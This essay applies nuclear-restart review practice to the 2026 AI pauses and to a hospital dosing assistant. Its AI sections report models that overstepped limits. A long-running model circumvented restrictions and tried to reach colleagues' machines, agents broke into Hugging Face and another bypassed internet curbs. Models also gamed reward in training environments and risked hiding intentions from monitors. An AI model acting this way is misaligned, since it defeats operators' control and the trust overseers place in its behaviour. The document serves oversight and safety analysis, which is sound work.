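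The managers responsible for the facility write a plan of action, which sets the review's breadth, and the official who will authorise the restart has to approve it. The leader of the review team then writes an implementation plan, which sets the depth. In a full review, the contractor's team reviews first, and a DOE team then does its own review.

It makes sense for the managers to propose the breadth because they know the facility best, but they also have the most to gain from a short list. Requiring them to justify each core requirement they leave out limits the temptation to cut too much, since there are only 14 core requirements and the official can read every justification before approving the plan. At Millstone, by contrast, outsiders chose the sample because nobody could have reviewed all 88 systems again in depth.

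Letting the team set the depth of review also prevents managers from limiting it to a superficial check. If managers put training on the list, for example, the team can interview operators or watch a drill rather than just glance at the attendance records.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the team may discover halfway through that the plan of action left out something important. Examining the listed items in more depth will not fix the omission, so the team needs a way to ask for more breadth, and the authorising official has to be willing to delay the restart while the team checks what was missed.

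### Three objections to outside review

The public's complaint about payment at Millstone applies to most outside reviews, since the operator usually pays. NRC inspectors found that Sargent & Lundy's reviewers didn't hesitate to report problems, and saw no sign that its managers suppressed any. The hundreds of trivial findings support this. However, a firm can be strict about small errors, which cost its client little, and still hesitate to report one that would stop a restart. The 12-month ban on new work reduced the incentive to be lenient but didn't remove it, because other nuclear companies might also prefer a lenient reviewer. The incentive would be weaker if the regulator chose the firm and the operator only paid the bill.

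Outside reviewers also know less about the plant than the company does. Sargent & Lundy closed 241 of its 974 valid reports after the company supplied more information showing that nothing was wrong, and another 98 described problems the company had already found. The company therefore learned nothing new about the plant from about a third of the reports. Most contact had to be in writing, which made this worse because the reviewers often had to send a second request to explain the first.

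Employees who work on a system every day may know why it should be on the list, and reviewers can learn this from them if they feel safe to speak. According to Taylor, an allegation about unit 1's fuel pool led to the NRC's first demands for information. The NRC had twice penalised the company in the previous three years over harassment and intimidation, and in October 1996 it ordered the company to hire a second outside organisation to oversee its handling of employees' safety concerns.

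Operators are likely to object most to the delay. Sargent & Lundy worked for about a year, with around 75 reviewers at a time, and its final report, *Millstone Unit 3 Independent Corrective Action Verification Program*, fills five volumes and 1,300 pages. The review did not add a full year to the shutdown, because the firm started when the company had finished searching half of the systems and worked alongside it after that. An outside reviewer can start on the list even earlier, before the team has tested anything. Adding an item at that stage also takes much less work than reopening the review just before the restart.

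### What a reviewer of an AI restart would need

An AI developer could use the same approach with far fewer hours, but the reviewer would need three things the developer may be reluctant to provide.

The reviewer needs the full inventory, not just the items the team chose to re-validate. For an AI service, this means every model, prompt, data source, tool, permission and outside connection, as well as any workload the developer plans to resume. A reviewer can't spot a forgotten server by walking through a building, the way a nuclear inspector can spot an unlisted pump, so the reviewer should build a second inventory from other records, such as bills, login records and network traffic.

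Comparing the two inventories gives a rough estimate of how many parts both missed. Suppose the team lists 90 parts, the reviewer independently finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The reviewer has found 80% of the team's parts. If the reviewer also found about 80% of all parts, the total is about 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two lists together contain 98 parts, so about two are probably still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the team and the reviewer tend to miss the same things, such as a program that runs once a year.

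The reviewer also needs the reason for each exclusion. If three of the 32 assumptions that the shop deferred could in fact cost more than its $5,000 limit, a reviewer who re-rates eight at random has a 41% chance of missing all three. Re-rating 16 still leaves an 11% chance. With a list this short, reading all 32 reasons is better, and at ten minutes each it would take less than a day. The reviewer can then test a few of the least convincing ones.

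A useful reason for an exclusion includes something the reviewer can check. "This program cannot reach the payment system" is more useful than "low risk" because the reviewer can try to reach the payment system from that program. If the attempt succeeds, the reviewer should recheck every other exclusion that relied on the same kind of reason.

Finally, the reviewer needs the right to add items to the scope. Without it, a reviewer who finds an omission can only write it down and hope the developer acts. During its inspections at Millstone, the NRC asked Sargent & Lundy to extend its work in several areas, including electrical controls and radiation-dose calculations. Most of these extensions turned up nothing further, and anyone who grants this right has to accept such results.

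A reviewer with an unlimited right to add items could stall a restart indefinitely. The developer and reviewer could agree on a limit beforehand, such as ten days of extra checks that the reviewer can order without permission. The person who authorises the restart would decide on any further checks, and would have to give a written reason for refusing them. The two sides should also agree on which findings will widen the scope, and by how much, before either knows the test results.

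Few outsiders know large AI systems well enough to do this work. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that have investigated AI incidents, are among them. A developer with several teams could also ask one team to review another's list. The reviewers would understand the software and could start immediately, but they would have the same employer and probably many of the same assumptions. Internal review would be reasonable for the shop's refund service, where the worst loss is a few thousand dollars, but a poor choice for a system that could seriously harm people outside the company.

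## How AI developers chose what to restart in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models, each suspended some of their work in 2026 after models took actions that nobody had authorised. Both then had to decide which work could return, in what order and with what new safeguards. They set the scope of the restart themselves, with no outside body like the NRC's restart panel to approve it.

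AI developers mostly decided piece by piece what to restart. The same model may answer maths questions in one workload and, in another, write programs and run them on a networked machine. The networked workload could do far more harm, so a single decision about the model would be too strict for the maths or too lenient for the programs. Anthropic often used an even smaller unit, the reinforcement learning environment, which is a set of tasks with the tools a model can use and the procedure that scores its work.

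| Stoppage in 2026 | What the developer paused | Unit of choice | What came back early | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of a long-running model | One model | Limited internal access | Wider access |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Each environment | Environments that passed review | Flagged environments, until fixed |
| OpenAI, July and August | Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, and some training | Each workload | A restricted way to run code | Many Astra and cyber workloads, and the largest training run |
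| Anthropic, July and August | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Each evaluation or environment | Its own cyber evaluations | Environments that needed manual review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use on its most capable models | A whole class of models | Training and internal use, with no live internet during training | The model that caused the pause |

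### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI was giving staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once followed a benchmark's instructions to post results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on the company's chat system.

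OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Many older controls checked one action at a time, which doesn't work well when a problem is visible only across several steps.

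Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July, several weeks after the restart, the company had seen no serious circumvention of them.

OpenAI chose this scope almost entirely by cause. Tests built from real failures are a good starting point, and OpenAI found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. But these tests cover only known failures, as did FirstEnergy's check that its new method would have caught earlier faults. The replays were also inexact, because the model may act differently in the same situation.

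The severity ratings are harder to accept. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. If OpenAI rated these cases by their outcomes, it credited the safeguards for results that were due to luck. The damage might still have been small if the command had worked, since it would have affected only one machine, but a reviewer would want to see that argument.

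The post also does not describe a search for the same behaviour in other workloads. OpenAI later published a timeline of the July incident that lists related signs on 12 May, 26 May and 26 June. OpenAI might have connected these signs earlier through an extent-of-condition review, although it may have done one without reporting it.

### Restarting after the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act through tools) escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some resumed under the new controls, while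 others needed further changes.

The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

OpenAI applied its strictest rules to all cyber-related workloads and to any workload involving Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 7 August, it had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its risk policy. A significant number of these workloads were still paused on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure environments.

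This was a ranking by risk. Like RAW, it didn't require knowing how often Astra would attack something, so it suited a new model with almost no operating record.

Safety and alignment work was first in line to move to the new environments. Alignment research studies how to make models behave as their developers intend. It makes sense to restart it early because it can produce the evidence a company needs to judge everything else. But work done for safety purposes can still be hazardous. Safety evaluations often remove a model's usual restrictions to find out what it can do, and the July incident began in one of these evaluations. OpenAI reduced this problem by requiring the work to meet the new security standard before it restarted.

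Doing small training runs before large ones is like raising a reactor's power gradually. A fault in a small run can do less damage, and staff can practise stopping the run. The comparison is limited because a reactor at half power is the same machine, whereas a larger training run may produce a model that can do things its predecessors could not. OpenAI had just seen this with the long-running model, which found a way out where earlier ones had stopped trying. A clean small run is therefore good evidence that the safeguards work at a basic level, but weaker evidence that they will hold against a more capable model.

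OpenAI also left one model out of the restart. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that an internal research prototype had taken part in the attack, and that the company had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

### The cost of monitoring only the riskiest work

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on those models' main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its highest-risk workloads. It did not monitor all the other runs that used tools. The Hugging Face incident came from an evaluation.

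Cost was presumably at least part of the reason for limiting coverage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 machines to run its models. Monitoring everything would take another 200 machines, while monitoring only the riskiest 40% of activity would take 80. Saving 120 machines is sensible if the developer has ranked the risks correctly, but a wrong ranking leaves the activity that most needs monitoring without it and reduces the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

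OpenAI then widened the requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, the requirement also covered all other use with tools. A rule based on capability and access is easier to apply than a judgement about each workload, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which task will go wrong.

The monitor first uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity, then passes possible problems to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

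Part of this depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) noted that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in it.

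That makes the training process part of the monitor's dependency closure. If a scoring procedure accidentally rewards a model for how its reasoning reads, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the monitor less effective even if no one had changed it. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that this scoring error had affected a fraction of its training runs.

### Anthropic's training environments

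Anthropic's pauses came after two sets of incidents. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause.

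Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. Before restarting its own, it installed a program that can block an escape attempt and end the task, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated machines. It also searched the records of recent internal evaluations for similar problems, a check known as an extent-of-condition review. It found that models had used several faulty configurations, but found no case in which this compromised a system outside the test environment.

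Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused, some pending human review and others pending an improved monitor.

Anthropic had already reviewed its environments in spring, before the incidents. Its staff were creating them faster than the review system could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating. A model might learn to fool the scoring program, for example, instead of doing the task. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the system that runs them and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before entering another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments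 in use for problems including broken tasks and rewards for cheating.

This approach comes closest to checking everything, which made sense because the fault was widespread and came from the process that produced the environments. Some faults still got through because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning, where a small change could matter most.

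Anthropic also tested whether environments were the right thing to examine. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments known to reward or allow cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is fairly strong evidence that bad environments can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the real incidents, because a normally trained model sees far fewer bad environments and Anthropic says they were not the only cause.

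In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating in a training run for Mythos Preview, went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and continued from there. This remedy has no nuclear equivalent. A developer that keeps such copies can remove a fault without working out everything the fault affected, but it has to know when the fault began, and an old copy may already contain a fault that nobody has noticed.

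Anthropic acknowledges that its security work in spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Both companies had therefore paid less attention to the kind of workload in which their most serious incidents happened. A restart team could reasonably treat this as a warning about all tests, since people tend to see tests as protection and forget that they can do harm.

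Anthropic said in a later assessment that its checks before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The company has added tests for the behaviour it saw, including a task that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot during an ordinary search for information about a blogger. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use on its most capable models, according to the company's account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

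News reports give different dates. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early version of a Reuters story, gives 2 September. OpenAI's 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), and its earlier incident report both give 20 September. The Reuters date is probably a typing error.

OpenAI's response was broader than its workload-by-workload restart in August. The broader response was reasonable because the same safety function, keeping models off the internet, had failed twice in about two months. After a second failure, a reviewer should doubt the earlier review as well as the part that failed. The task involved also shows the limits of ranking workloads by subject matter, since a search exercise sounds much safer than a cyber one.

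Prevention failed in this incident, but detection worked at least partly, because a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, people were unsure whether it was supposed to. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged, although the August procedure allowed half an hour for ruling out a false alarm. A drill like the one described earlier for the refund service might well have exposed this confusion.

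Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming (deliberately attacking its own system to find weaknesses). It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring procedure had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning a model is expensive, but it removes the need to prove that the model has not learned something undesirable.

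For the red-teaming, OpenAI used teams of agents built on its most cyber-capable models. After July, it had cut many of the research environment's outside connections but kept some to services for measurements, logs and logins. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, and the weaknesses gave them limited forms of internet access.

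Reviewing workloads only one at a time can miss flaws in the services they share. Two hundred workloads can each pass a review and still depend on one logging service, and a flaw in that service affects all of them. Logging is also easy to leave out of a review that concentrates on what the model does, because it is a support function. The reviewers of the August restart had apparently accepted these connections or had not checked them deeply enough.

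OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October after repairing the weaknesses and tightening the network. It now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, with no live internet access. The company can test this restriction more easily than it can prove that a model will behave well online. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

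OpenAI said that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors, so the restart still depended on the monitors. The red-teaming also has a built-in limit, because the attackers were existing models and training is meant to produce a better one. OpenAI has set aside computing power to keep attacking its own system, which helps if the attackers improve along with the model in training.

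### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a safety case doesn't have to put a number on the risk.

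For a training run, the main claim might be that the run cannot seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- A monitor will detect any attempt that succeeds.
- Staff can stop the run within an hour.

Each claim needs evidence, such as a failed attempt to connect or the result of a drill. This structure helps developers choose what to re-validate, because if a claim turns out to be false, they can identify every run that relied on it. OpenAI said its September safety case had assumed versions of the first two claims. If its other runs relied on the same assumption about the network, that would explain why it paused so many of them.

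The September incident also shows that writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone tests it. A company can produce a well-organized argument in which the weakest claim has the least evidence. Reviewers should probably spend most of their time trying to disprove the claims that would do the most damage if false.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and says they probably can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By late October, OpenAI had made large-scale red-teaming part of the cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

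OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves a lot of discretion, and neither body is fully outside the organisation.

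### What METR and Redwood Research checked

METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI. They assessed how the models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says this assessment informed the company's own analysis. They also carried out a trial review of the company's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August.

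For the trial, each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the internal activity of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

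This estimate is probably their most useful result for a restart team, because it measures what the list left out. If the monitor catches 90% of the bad actions it can see, and bad actions are spread evenly across the traffic, it would catch between 68% and 85% of all bad actions. The real figure could be lower if agents misbehave more in traffic the monitor can't see.

OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs were to the monitoring system, which was separate from the network gap that caused the September pause. But the October restart also relied on monitoring, so the missing verification matters to the restart too. The two researchers had examined the system as it stood on or before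 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

Neither piece of work reviewed the restart list, and the public accounts don't describe any outsider checking which workloads OpenAI chose to resume in August or October. Anthropic also planned a METR review, but that review was to cover Anthropic's incidents.

### What the companies published

As of late November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a full inventory of its workloads or environments. OpenAI described categories, such as cyber-related work, and said a "significant number" of workloads were paused. Anthropic gave the percentage of environments that were flagged, but not the total number of environments. More than 10% of 200 environments would be a month's work for a small team, but more than 10% of 20,000 would be over 2,000 environments, and readers would have much more reason to wonder how well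 they were checked.

OpenAI and Anthropic published more about what they did not restart. OpenAI named the deactivated prototype and the model whose training it abandoned, and said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. Anthropic gave two reasons why some environments were still shut. Neither company published a complete list of what it had left out, with a reason for each item.

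Developers made their restart criteria only partly public. OpenAI announced its two conditions in September, before it restarted, but did not say how much red-teaming would be enough. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company also did not explain what improvements would justify giving models internet access again. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" for the teams it moved to security work in spring, but did not state the criteria in its August post.

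The most specific published criteria are those Anthropic wrote for outside evaluators. Before each cyber evaluation, evaluators should confirm that the test environment is isolated. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, check that the task can be solved, and tell the model exactly what is out of bounds. An outsider could check whether an evaluator had done these things. Anthropic says it follows these criteria too.

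The companies also announced most restarts after the fact. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, so nobody outside the company could use it to question the scope beforehand.

### Speed and secrecy

The developers have a serious case for restarting quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI felt great urgency to advance its safeguards and prepare for similar AI development elsewhere. If one company stops for a year, its competitors may reach the same capabilities with weaker protections. Long pauses also interrupt safety research. OpenAI argues that some failures appear only in use, so a limited restart under close monitoring can reveal more than further testing.

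This is a good argument for restarting in stages but a less convincing one for restarting everything soon, because a company can learn from limited use while keeping its riskiest workloads paused. The September failure also suggests that a hurried review may take more time than it saves. Anthropic says that pressure from competitors is a reason for governments and companies to agree on a verifiable way of pacing the whole field, and that each company should meanwhile put safety ahead of speed.

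Developers also have practical reasons for secrecy. A detailed inventory could show an attacker which systems still have weaknesses, and AI companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the trial was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

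Critics reply that a review is not independent if the company can edit the published findings and refuse the reviewers access next time. Reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. The published summary was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence against heavy censorship, but readers can't tell what else the full report contained. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees.

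The security argument justifies hiding the details of an unrepaired weakness, but not how many workloads a company paused, how many it restarted, or how many of those an outsider checked. At Millstone, reviewers published their findings online two business days after sending them to the owner. An AI developer may need a longer delay and some redactions, but it could give its reviewers the full inventory and publish the totals without telling an attacker much.

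## A worked example: restarting a hospital's AI dosing assistant

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design the off switch for an AI tool before launching it. The example below covers switching a tool back on. The hospital, its software and its figures are invented, but the studies cited are real.

The hospital writes about 1,000 drug orders a day. For each order, an AI model reads the patient's record and suggests a dose. A simple program, the dose-limit rule, blocks any dose outside the range in a drug table, and a pharmacist checks the rest. The model takes its dosing information from the same drug table, so one wrong entry affects both the model and the rule.

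The hospital suspends the assistant for ten weeks because the model has twice read ".5 mg" of morphine in a doctor's note as 5 mg. The rule let both doses through, since 5 mg is normal for many adults, but a pharmacist caught them. Because the model's misreading caused the suspension, the model goes on the re-validation list. An extent-of-condition review adds other risky number formats, such as "1.0 mg", which the model could read as 10 mg.

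### Ranking the four parts

A patient can come to harm in two ways. The model may suggest a dangerous dose that both the rule and the pharmacist miss. Or the drug table may be wrong, in which case the rule can't help and only the pharmacist can prevent the harm. Before the pause, the hospital's estimates for each order were:

- w = 0.001, the chance that the model suggests a dangerous dose
- g = 0.05, the chance that the rule misses it
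- h = 0.1, the chance that the pharmacist misses a dangerous dose
- s = 0.00001, the chance that the order relies on a wrong table entry

If the failures are independent, the risk per order is

R = h × (w × g + s) = 0.1 × (0.00005 + 0.00001) = 0.000006

That is 0.6 harms per 100,000 orders, or about two a year at this hospital.

| Part | Chance of failure | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (w) | 0.001 | 0.83 | 830 |
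| Dose-limit rule (g) | 0.05 | 0.83 | 17 |
| Pharmacist's check (h) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Shared drug table (s) | 0.00001 | 0.17 | 16,700 |

All four parts are far above the nuclear industry's usual thresholds of 0.005 for FV and 2 for RAW, so all four stay on the list. The ranking is more useful for deciding how to check each part. The pharmacist has the highest FV because both kinds of harm can happen only if the pharmacist's check misses the dangerous dose. The pharmacist's RAW is only 10 because pharmacists already miss one dangerous dose in ten, so missing all of them would multiply the risk by ten.

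The drug table has the lowest FV and by far the highest RAW, at 16,700. That RAW is calculated as if every entry were wrong, which is unlikely. But even one wrong entry, for a drug that appears in one order in 50, would raise the risk about 330 times, to roughly two harms a day.

Trial orders can't confirm a value of s this small, but the table has a fixed number of entries, so the team can check every entry against a separate reference.

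### What happened during the ten weeks

The vendor updated the model to fix the decimal problem. The hospital reran 10,000 past orders for which pharmacists had agreed on the right dose. The old version had made 10 dangerous errors and the new one made 30, so w tripled. The new version reads decimals correctly, but 20 of its errors concern infusions, where it confuses the hourly rate with the daily total.

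The pharmacists spent the pause checking doctors' own orders, which contain different mistakes, and several new colleagues have never used the assistant. The hospital planted 200 wrong doses among practice orders, and the pharmacists missed 40. They had missed 20 in the same exercise before the assistant's original launch, so h has doubled. The risk is now

R = 0.2 × (0.003 × 0.05 + 0.00001) = 0.000032

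This is about 5.3 times the old risk. The hospital could expect one harm a month instead of two a year.

Suppose the hospital accepts at most one harm per 100,000 orders. The current figure is 3.2. If the pharmacists practise until they again miss only 10%, it falls to 1.6. If the hospital instead keeps the assistant switched off for infusions, w returns to about 0.001 and the figure falls to 1.2. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they bring the figure back to 0.6, so the hospital plans to do both.

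The drug table may have changed too. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced its commercial drug database. The new database covered fewer drugs and lacked two types of alert, and its supplier updated it weekly instead of monthly. With weekly updates, the table in this example would have changed ten times during the pause. The team should look for missing drugs as well as wrong numbers, because the rule has no limit to apply to a drug that isn't in the table.

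### How believable the estimates are

Real hospitals have little data for such estimates. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety organisation, points out that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had seen an output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had.

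Vendors publish some figures, but they have products to sell. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, which found that its own dose-checking tool outperformed general AI models. Even if that is true, a hospital would still have to test its own model on its own orders.

Human error rates provide a rough comparison for w. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* found 10 errors in 4,258 orders, or about 0.2%. A physician judged that none of them could have caused harm. A model that makes a dangerous error in 0.1% of orders would therefore probably be worse than these pharmacists, even if its total error rate were similar.

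The estimate for g depends on whether the rule blocks a dose or only warns about it. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Many of those alerts were false alarms, so overriding them was often reasonable. But if prescribers overrode correct dose warnings just as often, g would rise from 0.05 to about 0.89 and the original risk would be 15 times as high. A single changed setting could turn the block into a warning, and checking that setting takes only a minute.

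The estimate for h is probably the weakest. Patient Safety Solutions notes that in other industries, supervisors checking someone else's work may make errors at least 10% of the time, which fits the invented figure. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors. It also cites a simulated emergency in which nurses working alone caught 9% of dosing errors and pairs caught 33%.

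The way people work also makes a large difference. At a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked two groups of almost 40,000 prescriptions that software had already approved. According to *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, they judged 1% improper under a new way of working and 0.24% under the usual one. If the two groups contained similar prescriptions, the pharmacists working in the usual way missed at least three-quarters of the improper ones.

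A ten-week gap could also have more than doubled h. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for nuclear regulators, includes a worksheet that starts with a 1% chance of misdiagnosing a problem and multiplies it by ten if the person has little experience or training. These pharmacists worked throughout the pause, so a factor of ten seems too high for most of them, though perhaps not for the new colleagues.

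The failures are probably not independent either, because a wrong morphine dose that passes the rule usually looks normal, which makes it harder for a pharmacist to notice. If pharmacists miss 30% of such doses instead of 10%, the original risk rises from 0.6 to 1.6 harms per 100,000 orders. NRC has published a model of dependent failures that takes the probability calculated under independence as a minimum and adds to it.

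Errors in the drug table pose a similar problem. ISMP explains that a second person often repeats a mistake that comes from a shared outside cause, such as a badly designed label. If the pharmacists look up doses in the same table, they may miss every wrong entry. The table would then account for two-thirds of the original risk instead of one-sixth. Giving the pharmacists a separate reference is an easy way to prevent this, and the team should confirm that they use it.

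### The audit log and the conversion library

The risk calculation leaves out the assistant's audit log, which records every suggestion and what happened to it. The log can't stop a wrong dose, so it has an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1. But a team listing safety functions would include it, because staff need it to detect a fault and find the patients affected.

Suppose the wrong table entry described earlier appears on the day of the restart and causes two harms a day. Staff could find it after two or three harms if they review the log daily, but there could be 60 if they review it monthly. The risk formula gives the chance of harm per order and does not account for how long a fault continues.

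*Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* gives a real example. Staff reported that infusion pumps had stopped filling in the rate from electronic orders. The organisation had recently upgraded its pharmacy and records software, but people dismissed the idea that the upgrades were the cause. Reports of pump data then showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. The upgrades had caused the failures, and the same reports later confirmed that the repair had worked.

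The assistant therefore can't restart until the log works. The team places ten test orders, some with wrong doses, and asks a pharmacist who doesn't know the details to find them in the log. The team also checks that an alert reaches the person on duty.

Tracing the dependency closure adds another item, a small library that converts units, such as pounds to kilograms. The hospital's IT staff installed a new version during the pause, and the model, the rule and the pharmacist's screen all use it. A child who weighs 44 pounds weighs about 20 kilograms. If the library returned 44, the model would suggest more than twice the right dose, the rule would accept that dose as suitable for a 44-kilogram patient, and the pharmacist would see "44 kg".

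*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes the same danger in ordering medicines for children, where people think in pounds but calculate doses in kilograms. An engineer can easily test the library by entering 20 weights with known answers and checking what the model, the rule and the screen each receive. Testing only the library could miss a program that converts the weight a second time.

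Changes to ordinary hospital software often break safety checks in this way. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found that similar faults recurred across organisations, some after system upgrades and updates to the codes used in records. At one Boston hospital, an alert about thyroid tests for patients on a heart drug stopped working because another system had changed the drug's internal code.

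### The outside reviewer

The team leaves 14 items off the list and writes a reason for each. The hospital then asks a pharmacist from another hospital to review the exclusions. She picks the patient-weight feed, which copies weights from the nurses' records to the assistant every hour. The team had excluded it because "nobody has changed it".

That was true, but the feed's login had expired in the third week of the pause. The assistant kept the last weights it had received and displayed them without a date. The reviewer compares the assistant's weights for 50 returning patients with the nurses' records and finds six that are off by more than 10%. One baby has nearly doubled in weight, so the assistant would suggest about half the right dose. An adult who had lost a lot of weight could get too high a dose.

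The children's ordering system faced a similar risk. Nurses recorded weights in a separate program, so the hospital had to make sure the ordering system received each update.

An outdated weight weakens all three protections because the model, the rule and the pharmacist use the same number. If one order in 1,000 depends on a badly outdated weight, and the pharmacist misses half of the resulting errors, that adds 50 harms per 100,000 orders. This is about 16 times the risk the team had calculated after the pause, when it left out the feed.

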